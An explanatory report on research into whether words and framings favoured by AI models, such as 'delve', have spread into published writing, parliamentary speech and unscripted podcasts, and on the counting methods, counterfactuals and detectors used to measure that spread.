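# Measuring whether AI-originated words and framings spread into public discourse

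## What does it mean for public discourse to take up words or frames from AI?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Developers build one by fitting it to a very large collection of human writing, its training data. They then adapt the model for conversation to make an assistant, a chatbot for the general public such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok. In part of this adaptation, people compare possible answers and mark the ones they prefer. Juzek (2026) points out in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* that this procedure rewards whatever the raters like, which can include style as well as correctness. Training data end at a date called the training cutoff. For anything later, an assistant has to rely on what its user types or on web pages it retrieves while answering.

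OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Certain words that ChatGPT used much more often than human authors did, the best known being "delve", soon became far more common in scientific abstracts. Researchers have since looked for these words in news, on the web and in recorded conversation to learn whether people have begun to use them as their own. A harder question is whether people also pick up frames, or ways of presenting public issues, from AI. The evidence is fairly strong for words but thin for frames, and a finding about one does not carry over to the other.

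### How many people assistants reach

In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, 49% said they used chatbots and 24% used them daily (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). The share who used chatbots was 33% in 2024, but Pew worded the question differently then and asked only people who had heard at least a little about chatbots. In the 2026 survey, only 13% got news from chatbots. Many more read model-written text without opening a chatbot, as 60% said they read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, and another 10% were not sure whether they did.

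The widest survey of chatbot use for news is the yearly *Digital News Report* from the Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research centre at Oxford, which covers almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% called a chatbot their main source. The growth came largely from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette, a news industry trade publication, noted no rise in the UK or the US.

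Younger people and heavy news consumers are more likely to get news this way. The share is 17% in the youngest age group, compared with 5% in the oldest, and 18% among the heaviest news consumers, compared with 7% among people who get news once a day. People who follow the news that closely are probably also the ones who argue about it in public, so a small group of users could have a large audience. These differences also complicate comparisons between users and non-users, who would talk about the news differently even if no assistant existed.

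Among people who use chatbots for news, the most common use was asking a follow-up question (42%), and about a third wanted summaries. In both cases, the reader gets the assistant's account of a story in the assistant's wording.

None of these percentages measures exposure in the strict sense of how much of an assistant's output on a given issue a person has seen. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day to fix spreadsheets may never have read anything from it about hospitals.

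### From an assistant's wording to a speaker's own

Uptake means that people use a word, phrase or frame in their own writing or speech because AI assistants used it, whether they encountered it directly or through other people. Most of the difficulty is in showing that the assistants caused this use. For that to be true, an assistant must produce a wording more often than people would, people must encounter it, some of them must reuse it in sentences they compose themselves, and others must copy it from them.

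The first step in this process, in which AI models use certain words more often than people do, is well documented. Juzek gave GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, the first halves of 100,000 English news sentences and compared a twelve-word stretch of each continuation with one from the real ending. The verb "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's continuations and 16 of the human ones.

For the later links, Han (2026), in *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic*, adapts the linguist Salikoko Mufwene's account of language change, which treats a language as a pool of competing variants. Each speaker encounters only some of them, and the language changes as speakers select from what they encounter. Assistants alter the mix before speakers select from it. Let f be one variant, such as "delve" as an alternative to "explore" or "examine", and let E be everything in a speaker's surroundings that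 determines what they hear and read. The chance that the speaker encounters f is P(f | E), or P(f | E, M) once we add M, the part of those surroundings that comes from models. Han claims only that the two probabilities may differ.

Speakers may take a form from AI into ordinary use, take it up and then avoid it once they recognise it as machine-like, or never adopt it. Even a lasting rise in "delve" does not necessarily make the language more uniform, because people may go on saying "explore" and "examine" as before. Han speaks of convergence only where variation among the alternatives shrinks. Shared wording does not establish shared thinking either, and Han asks for separate measures of judgement, memory or reasoning to show that.

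### Four explanations for a rise

Researchers look for uptake in a corpus, a collection of texts or transcripts gathered for study. A common measure is document frequency, the share of documents in which a word occurs at least once. If 30 of 1,000 podcast episodes contain "delve", its document frequency is 3%, even if one host says the word forty times. A rise in document frequency is weak evidence of AI influence without a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without AI assistants. Researchers have to estimate this because nobody can observe a 2023 without ChatGPT. These estimates usually go wrong because of confounding, which occurs when an outside factor moves two things together and makes one look like the cause of the other.

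Four explanations could account for a word or frame becoming more common after 2022, and each should produce a different pattern in the data.

The plainest form of uptake is generated text, which a model wrote or reworded and a person then published. It raises a word's frequency even if the person's own vocabulary hasn't changed. Such text is common. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detection program on English-language pages from a large web archive. In a sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, they found signs of AI authorship on 10% of all pages and on more than a third of those that had appeared since ChatGPT's release. The detector also flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021, presumably mostly in error, but an error rate that small cannot account for the increase.

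If generated text explains a rise in a word's use, the rise should be steep in writing and weak or absent in unscripted speech. Many AI-favoured words should appear together in the same documents, and usage should shift soon after developers release a model that favours different words. From writing alone, though, it is very hard to tell generated text from real uptake. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) has this limit, because its word counts would look the same if authors had absorbed the style and written every sentence without an AI tool.

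Direct uptake means that people who use assistants start using the assistants' wording in sentences they compose themselves. It should appear even where no model can have supplied the words, such as in unrehearsed conversation. Heavier users should show it more than lighter users, and only after they started using assistants. Han adds a graded test, in which the more strongly a model favours a word, the more its use among people should grow, across many words and with topic and earlier trends held constant. When a new version of the model drops a word, people should use it less only after a delay, whereas generated text should change almost immediately.

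People can pick up words from AI second-hand, without ever having used a chatbot. They may hear "delve" from a colleague or read it on a web page produced with a model, then use it themselves and pass it on. If words spread this way, their use should rise among non-users later than among users, and it should follow ties of work, friendship or shared reading. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) simulate a network of agents who influence one another's choice of word. One well-connected source that never changed its word shifted much of the population towards that word, including agents with no link to the source. The simulation shows only that such spread is possible. Where second-hand spread is strong, comparing users with non-users will understate the assistants' effect, because non-users change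 too.

The remaining explanation is that assistants and the public both drew on a common source, or that the word was already becoming more common. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) found that "align", which appears on lists of AI-favoured words, rose by 37% in science and technology podcasts, from 18.8 uses per million words in the years before 2022 to 25.6 in the years after. But people also use "align" when they discuss aligning AI systems with human values, which more people were doing in those years, so the podcasters may have used the word because of their topic rather than because they had picked it up from assistants. Yakura and colleagues saw similar changes in their own podcast corpus, where "pandemic" and "vaccine" surged in 2020 and 2021, and "prompt" rose after 2022 because people had a new activity to describe. Anderson and colleagues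 add that many AI-favoured words were becoming more common before ChatGPT appeared, in which case the models may have picked up an existing trend and amplified it.

A rise of this kind should begin before the assistants' release or on the date of some other event. It should also be about as large, and start about as early, among people with little exposure as among people with a lot. Timing therefore helps distinguish it from second-hand uptake, which should reach less exposed people later.

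These explanations can all be true at once. A word that was already rising may rise faster because people pick it up from assistants, while generated text inflates the count further. The aim is to measure how much each contributes to the rise, which a before-and-after comparison alone cannot do.

### Frames and the waiting-list case

A frame is a way of presenting an issue. Frames are harder for a program to count than words, because two people can share a frame without having a phrase in common. The most useful definition here comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman, who wrote in *Framing* (1993) that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more ...", that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. Frames define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy, though a single text need not do all four. Entman's example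 is the cold war frame in American foreign news, which presented certain civil wars as problems, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral wrong and American support for the other side as the remedy.

Frames can change decisions even when the facts stay the same. Entman recounts an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people how to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that a programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble, but 22% chose the same programme when told that "400 people will die". Entman also warns that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced readers, because they bring frames of their own. Some of these come from the culture, which Entman describes as a stock of commonly invoked frames.

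The waiting-list case is an invented controversy in which a hospital lets patients sell their places in the queue for surgery. The buyer and seller swap places, so nobody else waits longer. A local newspaper reports the practice, and the hospital defends it in a statement. Within days, people are arguing about it online and asking AI assistants about it. Some treat it as a matter of fairness, others as a matter of personal liberty or efficiency.

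| Function | Fairness | Personal liberty | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Money decides who has surgery early | Critics want to forbid a deal that both patients want | A fixed queue ignores how much each patient loses by waiting |
| Cause | A hospital that allows trade in places | Officials who distrust patients' own choices | The rule of first come, first served |
| Judgement | Need should decide, and poor patients should not feel pressed to sell | Adults may give up what is theirs | The best system does the most good with the same number of operations |
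| Remedy | Ban the sales | Permit the sales, with informed consent | Run the sales through a supervised exchange |

"The rich are jumping the line" and "surgery should go to the sickest first" both frame the issue as one of fairness, though neither contains the word "fair". The hospital might also call its scheme fair in a statement that is otherwise about efficiency. Researchers therefore have to code such texts for meaning, which introduces errors of judgement that word counts avoid.

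Suppose that after two weeks, most of the assistants' answers and most of the letters in the newspaper treat the sales as a question of fairness. Some letter writers may have had an assistant draft their letters. Others may have asked an assistant about the story, adopted its view and written the letters themselves. Still others may have got that view from a columnist who had adopted it from an assistant. But the newspaper's first report may have quoted an angry patient who called the scheme unfair, and both readers and assistants may have followed that report. The story is newer than the assistants' training cutoffs, so they would have had to rely on reports like that one or on older debates about, say, the sale of organs.

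Readers could have thought of fairness without an assistant. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) note in *Method, Mind, and Morality* that when a new field has few frames of its own, people can build on "master frames", which are general moral notions such as fairness or justice. They studied how people make sense of AI, using newspaper articles, social media posts and interviews, so their work does not show that people take up frames from assistants. But a dispute over a new hospital practice similarly starts with few frames of its own, and many letters would probably have been about fairness even if no reader had consulted an assistant.

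## How are AI-favoured words found, and how far have they spread in writing?

To measure how far AI-favoured words have spread, researchers must first choose which words to count. Some compare a model's prose with human prose and list the words the model uses more often than people do. Others search published texts for words whose use jumped after ChatGPT's release and infer that models caused the jump.

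### Rewriting old texts

A direct comparison needs pairs of texts that differ only in whether a model has worked on them. Yakura and colleagues collected texts that people wrote before ChatGPT existed, including 7,182 abstracts from arXiv, an online archive of research papers, and 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron. They then asked several OpenAI models to polish the texts, improve them, or rephrase them more clearly. Each revision has the same subject as its original, so a word that appears far more often in the revisions reflects the models' word choice rather than the topic.

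For each word, they calculated the document frequency p in the originals and again in the revisions, adding one to both counts:

p = (documents containing the word + 1) / (all documents + 1)

Without the added ones, a word that never occurs in the originals would cause a division by zero. They then turned each p into odds, p / (1 − p), and took the natural logarithm. The log-odds ratio is the logarithm for the revisions minus the logarithm for the originals. A value of zero means the word occurs in as many revisions as originals, and a negative value means the model tends to remove it.

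Suppose a word occurs in 1 of 1,000 originals and 100 of 1,000 revisions. In the originals, p is 2/1,001, or about 0.2%, and the odds are 0.002. In the revisions, p is 101/1,001, or about 10%, and the odds are 0.112. The odds are about 56 times higher after revision, and the natural logarithm of 56 is about 4.0. The raw counts would have given a ratio of 111, so adding the ones halves the ratio for a word this rare. This caution is sensible because the higher ratio depends on a single original.

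A word's log-odds ratio varies with the model, the request and the kind of text, and nobody knows how often people use each combination. Yakura and colleagues therefore drew 1,000 random sets of weights for the combinations, calculated the ratio under each set, and used the median as the word's GPT score. Their main score covers scientific abstracts and the models GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo. "Delve" has the highest score, above 4, followed by "underscore", "comprehend", "bolster" and "boast".

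The wording of the request made little difference. The kind of text mattered more, mainly because people's own word choices vary with it. Students rarely write "underscore" in essays, for example, so a model that adds it to essays departs further from human use than one that adds it to abstracts.

Having a model rewrite older texts can also help explain a change in style that has already happened. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in papers on language technology, describes an example in its literature review. Mak and Walasek examined 4,820 student reports from 2016 to 2025 and found that their style changed after ChatGPT was released. When they had a GPT model rewrite the older reports, several of the same differences appeared. AI models are therefore a plausible source of the change, though the result does not rule out others.

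The method assumes that people use models roughly as the experiment did. Someone who asks a model to write a whole draft may get a different mix of words from someone who asks it to polish one. This is one reason to compare such scores with tests like Juzek's, where the model continued human sentences instead of revising them.

### Preferences change with each model

Yakura and colleagues found that revising arXiv abstracts with GPT-3.5-turbo raised the odds of "delve" appearing by a factor of about 380. The factor was about 100 for GPT-4-turbo, 40 for GPT-4o and 0.7 for GPT-5, which means GPT-5 used "delve" slightly less than the human authors had. GPT-5 also no longer overused most of the other signature words.

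A fixed word list therefore becomes outdated. If a researcher applies a list made from GPT-3.5-turbo to text from 2026, the counts may fall even as model use rises. Measuring uptake poses a different problem, because people may keep using a word after it becomes less common in model output. A list for measuring uptake has to match the models whose output people were reading at the time, which is why Yakura and colleagues left GPT-4o and GPT-5 out of the score they used to study the first 18 months after ChatGPT's release.

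### Excess vocabulary

The alternative is to use only published texts, without any model-written samples. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from studies of excess mortality, which compare deaths during the COVID pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. The study counted words in 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, an index of biomedical research.

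Their expected frequency for 2024, q, extends the change between 2021 and 2022 by two more years:

q = p(2022) + 2 × max(p(2022) − p(2021), 0)

The forecast leaves out data from 2023 because models could already have affected that year's abstracts. If a word occurred in 1.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 1.2% in 2022, its forecast frequency for 2024, q, is 1.6%. If its actual frequency, p, is 5.0%, the gap p − q is 3.4 percentage points and the ratio p/q is about 3.1. The ratio is useful for picking out rare words and the gap for common ones. A word whose use fell between 2021 and 2022 gets a flat forecast instead of a falling one, which makes the estimate of excess lower.

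"Delves" was 28 times as frequent in 2024 as forecast, and "underscores" almost 14 times. Among the common words highlighted, "potential" had the largest gap between actual and forecast frequency, at 5.2 percentage points. Single words had jumped before, such as "zika", which was 40 times as frequent as forecast in 2017, but no word had a gap of more than one point from 2013 to 2019. The number of words with excess use reached 190 during the pandemic and 454 in 2024.

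Kobak and colleagues sorted the excess words into content words, such as "masks", and style words, such as "intricate", without seeing which year each came from. Nearly all of the pandemic's excess words were content words, while nearly all of those from 2024 were style words, two thirds of them verbs. A new research topic would not easily explain a change of style across a whole field. Style words make good markers because they take no side on any issue, but this also limits their use for studying frames. In the waiting-list case, "fairness" and "consent" would count as content words, so an analysis of style words would leave them out.

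To estimate how many abstracts had gone through a model, Kobak and colleagues compared the observed and expected shares of abstracts containing at least one word from a set of markers. The gap was 13.6 percentage points for a set of 291 rarer style words and 13.4 points for a set of ten common words, including "across", "crucial" and "insights". The two sets have no words in common, so their agreement is reassuring. Averaging the two gaps gives the published estimate that models processed at least 13.5% of abstracts from 2024.

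Kobak and colleagues call this a lower bound because a model can write or edit an abstract without using any of the marker words. It is a lower bound only if the forecast is about right and models supplied the extra words. If some authors wrote "crucial" without a model's help because they had seen it so often, the gap includes their abstracts too. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate such borrowing from direct use of a model, though they expect the effect of borrowing to be much smaller and slower.

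The bound was about 5% for papers from the United Kingdom and Australia and about 20% for those from China, South Korea and Taiwan. Researchers who write in a second language may use language models more. But Kobak and colleagues point out that native speakers might use them just as often and be better at noticing and deleting the odd words, which would partly explain the low British figure.

### Mixture estimates

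A mixture estimate treats a collection of texts as a blend of human and model writing and estimates the share of each. If a word occurs in 2% of human documents, 22% of model documents of the same kind, and 6% of the documents under study, the blend would be 80% human and 20% model writing, since 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 22 = 6. In practice, researchers estimate the shares from many words at once. Unlike excess vocabulary, this method needs samples of both kinds of writing, so the result depends on how closely the model-written samples resemble what people get from assistants.

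Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, used this approach to track several kinds of public writing from January 2022 to September 2024. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which covers the same material, the researchers fitted their estimator on texts from 2021, or 2019 for United Nations press releases, and checked it on texts from January 2022 onwards. ChatGPT was not released until November 2022, so any share of AI-assisted text the estimator found before then was presumably error.

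| Texts | Estimated share before ChatGPT (mostly error) | Last estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the US consumer finance regulator | 1.5% | 17.7% (August 2024) |
| Company press releases on Newswire | 2–3% | 23.8% (September 2024) |
| LinkedIn job postings by small firms | 0–2% | 5–10% (October 2023) |

The estimated share of text from models in the United Nations releases rose from 3.1% in early 2023 to 13.7% in the third quarter of 2024. Only 3–4% of the text in all LinkedIn postings, including those from large firms, appeared to come from models, but the share reached 10–15% for some kinds of job at small firms founded after 2015. In the complaints, the share was higher in very urban areas than elsewhere (18.2% against 10.9%), but also slightly higher in areas with fewer graduates.

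In every one of these series, the share rose steeply within months of ChatGPT's release and then levelled off. Liang and colleagues could not tell whether adoption had slowed or the models' writing had become harder to recognise. Changes in the models cannot fully explain the levelling, because it began between the middle and end of 2023, when the free version of ChatGPT still used GPT-3.5. Later changes to the models might well have hidden some growth. These figures cover ChatGPT's first two years and are not estimates of current use.

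### Authors drop the words that give them away

In March and April 2024, researchers drew attention to several words as markers of ChatGPT use, among them "intricate", "meticulous", "pivotal" and "realm". In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) counted words in the abstracts of nearly 1.3 million arXiv papers from 2018 to 2024 and found that the best-known markers became less frequent from April 2024. "Significant" and "additionally", which ChatGPT also favours, kept rising in frequency.

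Geng and Trotta think authors had learned to avoid the notorious words. "Significant" is too ordinary to arouse suspicion, and the paper that identified it had 11 citations, compared with 87 and 58 for the two that publicised the rarer words. An earlier analysis attributed the decline to the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that the effect of a new model would have appeared later than the observed drop. The release may still have contributed to the decline, since GPT-4o used "delve" less than GPT-4-turbo did, but it could not have started a fall in April.

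The drop could have happened even if authors kept using models, because they can delete a word from the output or tell the model to leave it out. When Geng and Trotta forbade GPT-4o-mini to use "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" and "showcasing", it still used them, but much less often. Authors may have absorbed these words and then grown tired of them, or they may only have become better at editing generated text. The drop would look the same in both cases.

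Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, worked around this avoidance by choosing marker words that kept rising after the publicity. He searched the full text of articles in Dimensions, a large database covering all research fields, and based his forecast on each word group's fastest yearly growth before 2023. Use of "additionally", for instance, had never grown by more than 9% in a year, but grew by 20% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. In 2024, about 730,000 more articles than forecast (12.2% of that year's total) contained at least two of eight markers.

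Part of such a rise could come from the database now holding more full texts. As a control, Gray ran the same calculation for "red", "blue" and "yellow" and found an excess of only 0.6%. He also repeated the eight-word search in titles and abstracts alone, where the excess was 1.4% instead of 12.2%. A longer document is more likely to contain any given pair of words, so a share found in abstracts is a poor guide to the share in whole papers.

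### Counts up to 2026

Civil engineering abstracts contained more AI-favoured words in 2025 than in 2024. In *Have Large Language Models "Enhanced" the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?*, Sanger and Maurer (2026) applied a version of the excess-vocabulary method to 149,452 abstracts published by the American Society of Civil Engineers since 2000. They estimate that language models influenced 15.3% of the abstracts from 2024 and 26.9% of those from 2025.

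They chose their markers separately for each year so that the comparison didn't rely on an outdated list. "Employ" and "utilize" were among the common markers for 2024, but "offer", "demonstrate" and "insight" replaced them in 2025. "Underscore" was about 2,600% above its long-term trend in 2025, whereas "sustainable", which spread with a real movement in engineering, was never more than 96% above its trend in any year.

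Sanger and Maurer probably calculated their percentages less cautiously than Kobak and colleagues did. They used a trend line to find the marker words, but for the final estimate they subtracted only the share of abstracts that contained those words in 2022, with no allowance for further growth. Many of the words had been rising for a decade, so some of the increase would have happened anyway. They also chose the sets of words that separated the years most sharply, which tends to push the estimate up.

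The broadest recent evidence comes from a Pew study of the web. Bestvater and colleagues drew 10,000 English pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web since January 2021, or 490,000 pages in all, and found signs of AI authorship on 10% of pages in July 2026. They also found such signs on more than a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release, but this result applies only to pages with a publication date in their code, which make up 10–15% of pages and are not a random selection. However, Pew notes that another team, working with the Internet Archive, found AI text on almost the same share of newly published websites, 35%.

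On the dated pages, Bestvater and colleagues also counted 27 expressions that models favour, including "delve", "tapestry" and "testament". These rose from 11.9 uses per 10,000 words in the first half of 2023 to 25.7 in early 2024, peaked at 28.2 in late 2025, and stood at 26.0 in the first half of 2026. The starting figure dates from after ChatGPT's release, so it isn't a clean baseline. Em dashes increased later. They were no more common in late 2024 than in early 2023, but then more than doubled. The share of .com pages with signs of AI authorship also rose from under 4% to over 9% in the two years from 2024, a spread the researchers might have missed if they had followed only the words.

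That last share comes from a detector, a program that scores each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and Pew counted any page that scored at least 0.2. Pew checked the results by running 62,370 pages through a second detector. The two agreed on 96% of pages, but most pages are human-written, so even poor detectors would agree on most of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. Both detectors come from the same company, Pangram, so they may share some mistakes.

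Other detectors have done much worse. Geng and Trotta ran one called Binoculars on arXiv abstracts from 2018 to 2025 and found no change in the average score over time. It also gave similar scores to original abstracts and to versions revised by GPT-4o-mini, so it could hardly detect model-edited text in this material. Sanger and Maurer add that many detectors are biased against people who write English as a second language and do badly on kinds of text they were not trained on. A detector's result for a single page is therefore weak evidence, but a trend over many pages is more reliable, as long as the error rate stays about the same from year to year.

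### Words that were already rising

Matsui (2025), in *Delving Into PubMed Records*, tracked 135 words and short phrases that 15 earlier studies had linked to language models, using PubMed records from 2000 to 2024. For comparison, he also tracked 84 stock phrases of medical writing, such as "control group". Use of the stock phrases stayed fairly level on average. Use of the AI-associated terms began to rise steeply in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release, and rose faster in 2023 and 2024.

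A rise that began before ChatGPT distorts a study that forecasts each word's frequency from its own past less than it distorts a plain before-and-after comparison. The forecast already includes a steady rise, so that rise does not count as excess. Kobak and colleagues' finding of no clear excess of AI-associated style words just before ChatGPT is therefore compatible with the early rise in Matsui's list. That list may also exaggerate the early rise. Some of its words were chosen because earlier studies had seen them increase after ChatGPT, and a search for words that increased in 2023 tends to find words that were already increasing.

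Matsui considers whether tools such as the grammar checker Grammarly and the translation service DeepL caused the early rise, since researchers started using them in the same years. He doubts they had much effect, partly because most studies find that such tools simplify vocabulary.

The early rise is also a clue to why models favour these words. Like Anderson and colleagues, Matsui suspects that models picked up an existing trend and amplified it. He attributes the amplification to training on human preferences, which would explain why a model uses a word far more often than the texts it learned from do.

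The evidence for this account is mostly indirect. Alternatively, a model might carry words from one kind of writing into another, using in an abstract words that are normal in a magazine article. In *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2025) similarly suggest that a word's growth in research papers may depend on how often it occurs in non-academic texts. Researchers could test the two explanations by comparing a model's word choices before and after preference training. Outsiders can seldom do this for ChatGPT because OpenAI does not disclose enough detail about how it trains its models. The sharp drop in GPT-5's use of "delve" shows that such a preference can disappear from one model to another, but not which part of the training had produced it.

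### Generated text or people's own words?

These methods are no better than plain word counts at distinguishing generated text from writing by people who have adopted AI-favoured words. A mixture estimate would also label human writing as partly model-generated if people began to write more like models, and a detector might do the same.

AI-associated words increasingly appear together in the same papers, which suggests that generated text accounts for much of the rise. Kousha and Thelwall tracked 12 such terms in PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text biomedical papers. "Underscore" appeared in 3.6% of papers from 2022 and about 20% of those from 2024. Any two terms that both become common will appear together more often by chance, but their correlation allows for this. The correlation between "underscore" and "pivotal" rose from 0.03 to 0.45. Papers that used "underscore" six or more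 times were once extremely rare, but their number grew more than a hundredfold between 2022 and 2025.

Repeated use of a whole set of AI-favoured words in a single paper suggests a model more than a person who has picked up a word or two from colleagues, because a model applies all its word preferences to every text it revises. But an author who had absorbed the whole style might write the same way, and Kousha and Thelwall do not claim to separate generated text from edited text or from a wider change in how scientists write. If Kobak and colleagues are right that borrowing is small and slow compared with direct use, research papers are a poor place to look for borrowing, because the generated text would hide it.

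## Have people's own words changed in unscripted speech?

People in unrehearsed conversation cannot paste in a model's sentences, so if they start saying "delve" more often, the word has probably entered their own vocabulary. Yakura et al. and Anderson et al. both studied podcasts for this reason. Both found that AI-favoured words as a group became more common after ChatGPT's release, but their results differ for some of the best-known ones.

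### Speeches that a model drafted

Speech is a better test than writing only if it wasn't scripted. In September 2026, The Economist's *AI-written speeches are taking over politics* used a detector from Pangram, the company whose tools Pew used on web pages, to analyse British parliamentary debates. It estimated that AI had drafted one in ten of the words spoken, up from almost none in 2024. CityNews' *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (2026) reports that the same analysis flagged as much as 20% of what members of Canada's House of Commons said in late 2025.

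Stock phrases show a similar pattern. A Labour MP told PoliticsHome, a British political news site, that ChatGPT often opens parliamentary speeches with "I rise to speak". PoliticsHome counted the phrase 227 times in the first eight months of 2023, 131 times in the same months of 2024, and 601 times in the latest year it checked. The 2024 count is low partly because Parliament closed for a general election, so 2023 is the fairer comparison.

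Most of this increase probably comes from members reading AI-generated text aloud. One MP denied using AI at work, even though the detector flagged a quarter of his speeches. The detector may have been wrong, an aide may have used a model, or the MP may have picked up a model's way of speaking. A transcript alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained their detector on written statements from the British parliament and motions from the Swedish one. They avoided speeches partly because transcripts keep traces of spontaneous talk that models imitate badly. They found a steady increase in undisclosed AI use in both parliaments from 2022. LBC's *Are politicians allowed to use AI?* reported the British result, 243 of about 4,200 texts, as a count of speeches,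 but the texts were written statements, so the result is not evidence of how members talk.

### How Yakura and colleagues chose their podcasts

The July 2026 version of the paper by Yakura and colleagues uses a larger collection of podcasts and a stricter filter than earlier versions, but many accounts still give the old figures. Axios's *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) reported 740,249 hours of recordings, and Scientific American's *ChatGPT Is Changing the Words We Use in Conversation* described more than 700,000 hours of videos and podcasts. The new total is similar, at 737,083 hours, but it comes from 824,634 podcast episodes and no videos.

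The researchers began with 1,407,131 English-language episodes published between January 2017 and April 2026. They dropped very short and very long ones, then used software that tells voices apart to check ten minutes from the middle of each recording. They kept an episode only if those ten minutes had at least two speakers and four exchanges. This removed monologues but may have kept episodes in which two hosts read from a script.

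To catch scripted dialogue, three people who did not know the purpose of the study listened to clips from 399 episodes and rated how spontaneous they sounded. They listened for hesitations, repetitions, corrections, and fillers such as "um", with about five in 30 seconds as the dividing line. The researchers then trained a program to predict the ratings from the sound alone. It was right about 90% of the time on episodes outside its training data, so some scripted episodes must have slipped through.

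Scripted introductions are another weakness. The program assessed only the middle of each episode, but the word counts apparently cover whole recordings, since episodes in the collection average about 54 minutes. Hosts often read their introductions from a script, which a model may have written. Document frequency counts an episode if a word occurs even once, so a single "today we delve into" at the start would be enough for the episode to count. Yakura and colleagues could check this by counting words only in the middle section.

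One of the researchers earlier told Worldcrunch, a news site, that even religious podcasts had begun to use "delve" far more. The new version doesn't test that claim. It leaves out religious podcasts because only 16.2% of the episodes in a trial collection contained real dialogue. Most of the others had a single speaker, who may well have been reading.

Yakura and colleagues transcribed every episode with the same speech-recognition program and settings. They had noticed that "um" suddenly became more common in YouTube's own transcripts around May 2020, probably because YouTube had changed its software. A similar software change near the end of 2022 could have looked like an effect of ChatGPT. The program they used gets about 5% of words wrong, but it makes the same kinds of mistakes throughout, so it should not produce a jump at a particular date.

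They also had to separate the meanings of a word, because a raw count of "swift" includes Taylor Swift, a programming language and a banking network. They used a language model to sort the uses of each target word, then removed the irrelevant ones.

### A counterfactual for "delve"

Yakura and colleagues used a synthetic control as their counterfactual, estimating the expected use of "delve" from the use of other words, called donors.

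They first excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve". If people say "delve" where they used to say "explore", ChatGPT has made "explore" rarer, so its frequency no longer shows what would have happened without ChatGPT. Next, they kept only the half of the vocabulary with GPT scores nearest zero, which are the words that GPT models add or remove least when revising a text. From these, they took the 100 words whose document frequency had most closely followed that of "delve" over the six years before ChatGPT's release.

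They then looked for the weighted average of these donors that best reproduced the path of "delve" before the release:

synthetic frequency = w₁ × donor₁ + w₂ × donor₂ + … + w₁₀₀ × donor₁₀₀

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so most end up at or near zero. In science and technology podcasts, the largest were for "arc" (0.236), "dose" (0.198), "convey" (0.161), "trauma" (0.121) and "Mars" (0.107). These words are useful because people's use of them had changed in a similar way to their use of "delve", although only "convey" is close to it in meaning.

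The researchers calculated the counterfactual for each month after November 2022 by applying the same fixed weights to the donors' actual frequencies that month. Suppose a word used to occur in 2% of episodes, one donor in 1% and another in 3%. Weighting the donors equally gives 2%, which matches the word. If the donors later reach 1.2% and 3.2%, the counterfactual is 2.2%, and a word that has reached 3% is about 36% above it. The study applies the same method to the logarithms of the frequencies.

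Even a good counterfactual will miss by some amount. To learn how large a miss is normal, Yakura and colleagues ran a placebo test in which they repeated the procedure for each of the 100 donors, as if ChatGPT had favoured that word. For each one, they divided the average squared error after the release by the average squared error before it. The ratio for "delve" was 4.18. The p-value depends on how many placebos have a ratio at least as high:

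p = (number of such placebos + 1) / (number of placebos + 1)

"Delve" departed from its expected path more than any of the 100 comparison words (placebos) did, so p = 1/101, or about 0.010. This is the lowest p-value that 100 placebos allow, so a much larger effect would have given the same result. The p-value does not mean that there is a 1% chance that ChatGPT had no effect.

"Delve" stands out in every version of the analysis, though less sharply in some than in the main result, depending on how the researchers chose and weighted the donors. When they dropped the filters for meaning and GPT score, p rose to 0.050, which means that four of the 100 placebos did at least as badly as "delve". When they weighted donors simply by how similar their paths had been, p was 0.040. With only ten donors, it was 0.091, the lowest value that ten placebos allow.

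### "Delve" rose and then fell

In science and technology podcasts, the use of "delve" was 44% above its estimated level without ChatGPT from the 13th to the 18th month after ChatGPT's release, roughly December 2023 to May 2024. The effect was smaller or absent in other podcasts, and it did not last.

| Podcasts | 13–18 months after release (95% interval) | November 2025 to April 2026 (95% interval) |
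|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22% to +63%) | −15% (−35% to +8%) |
| Education | +32% (−5% to +75%) | −11% (−40% to +31%) |
| Business | +31% (0% to +67%) | −30% (−50% to +3%) |
| General sample | +9% (−15% to +32%) | −35% (−57% to −7%) |
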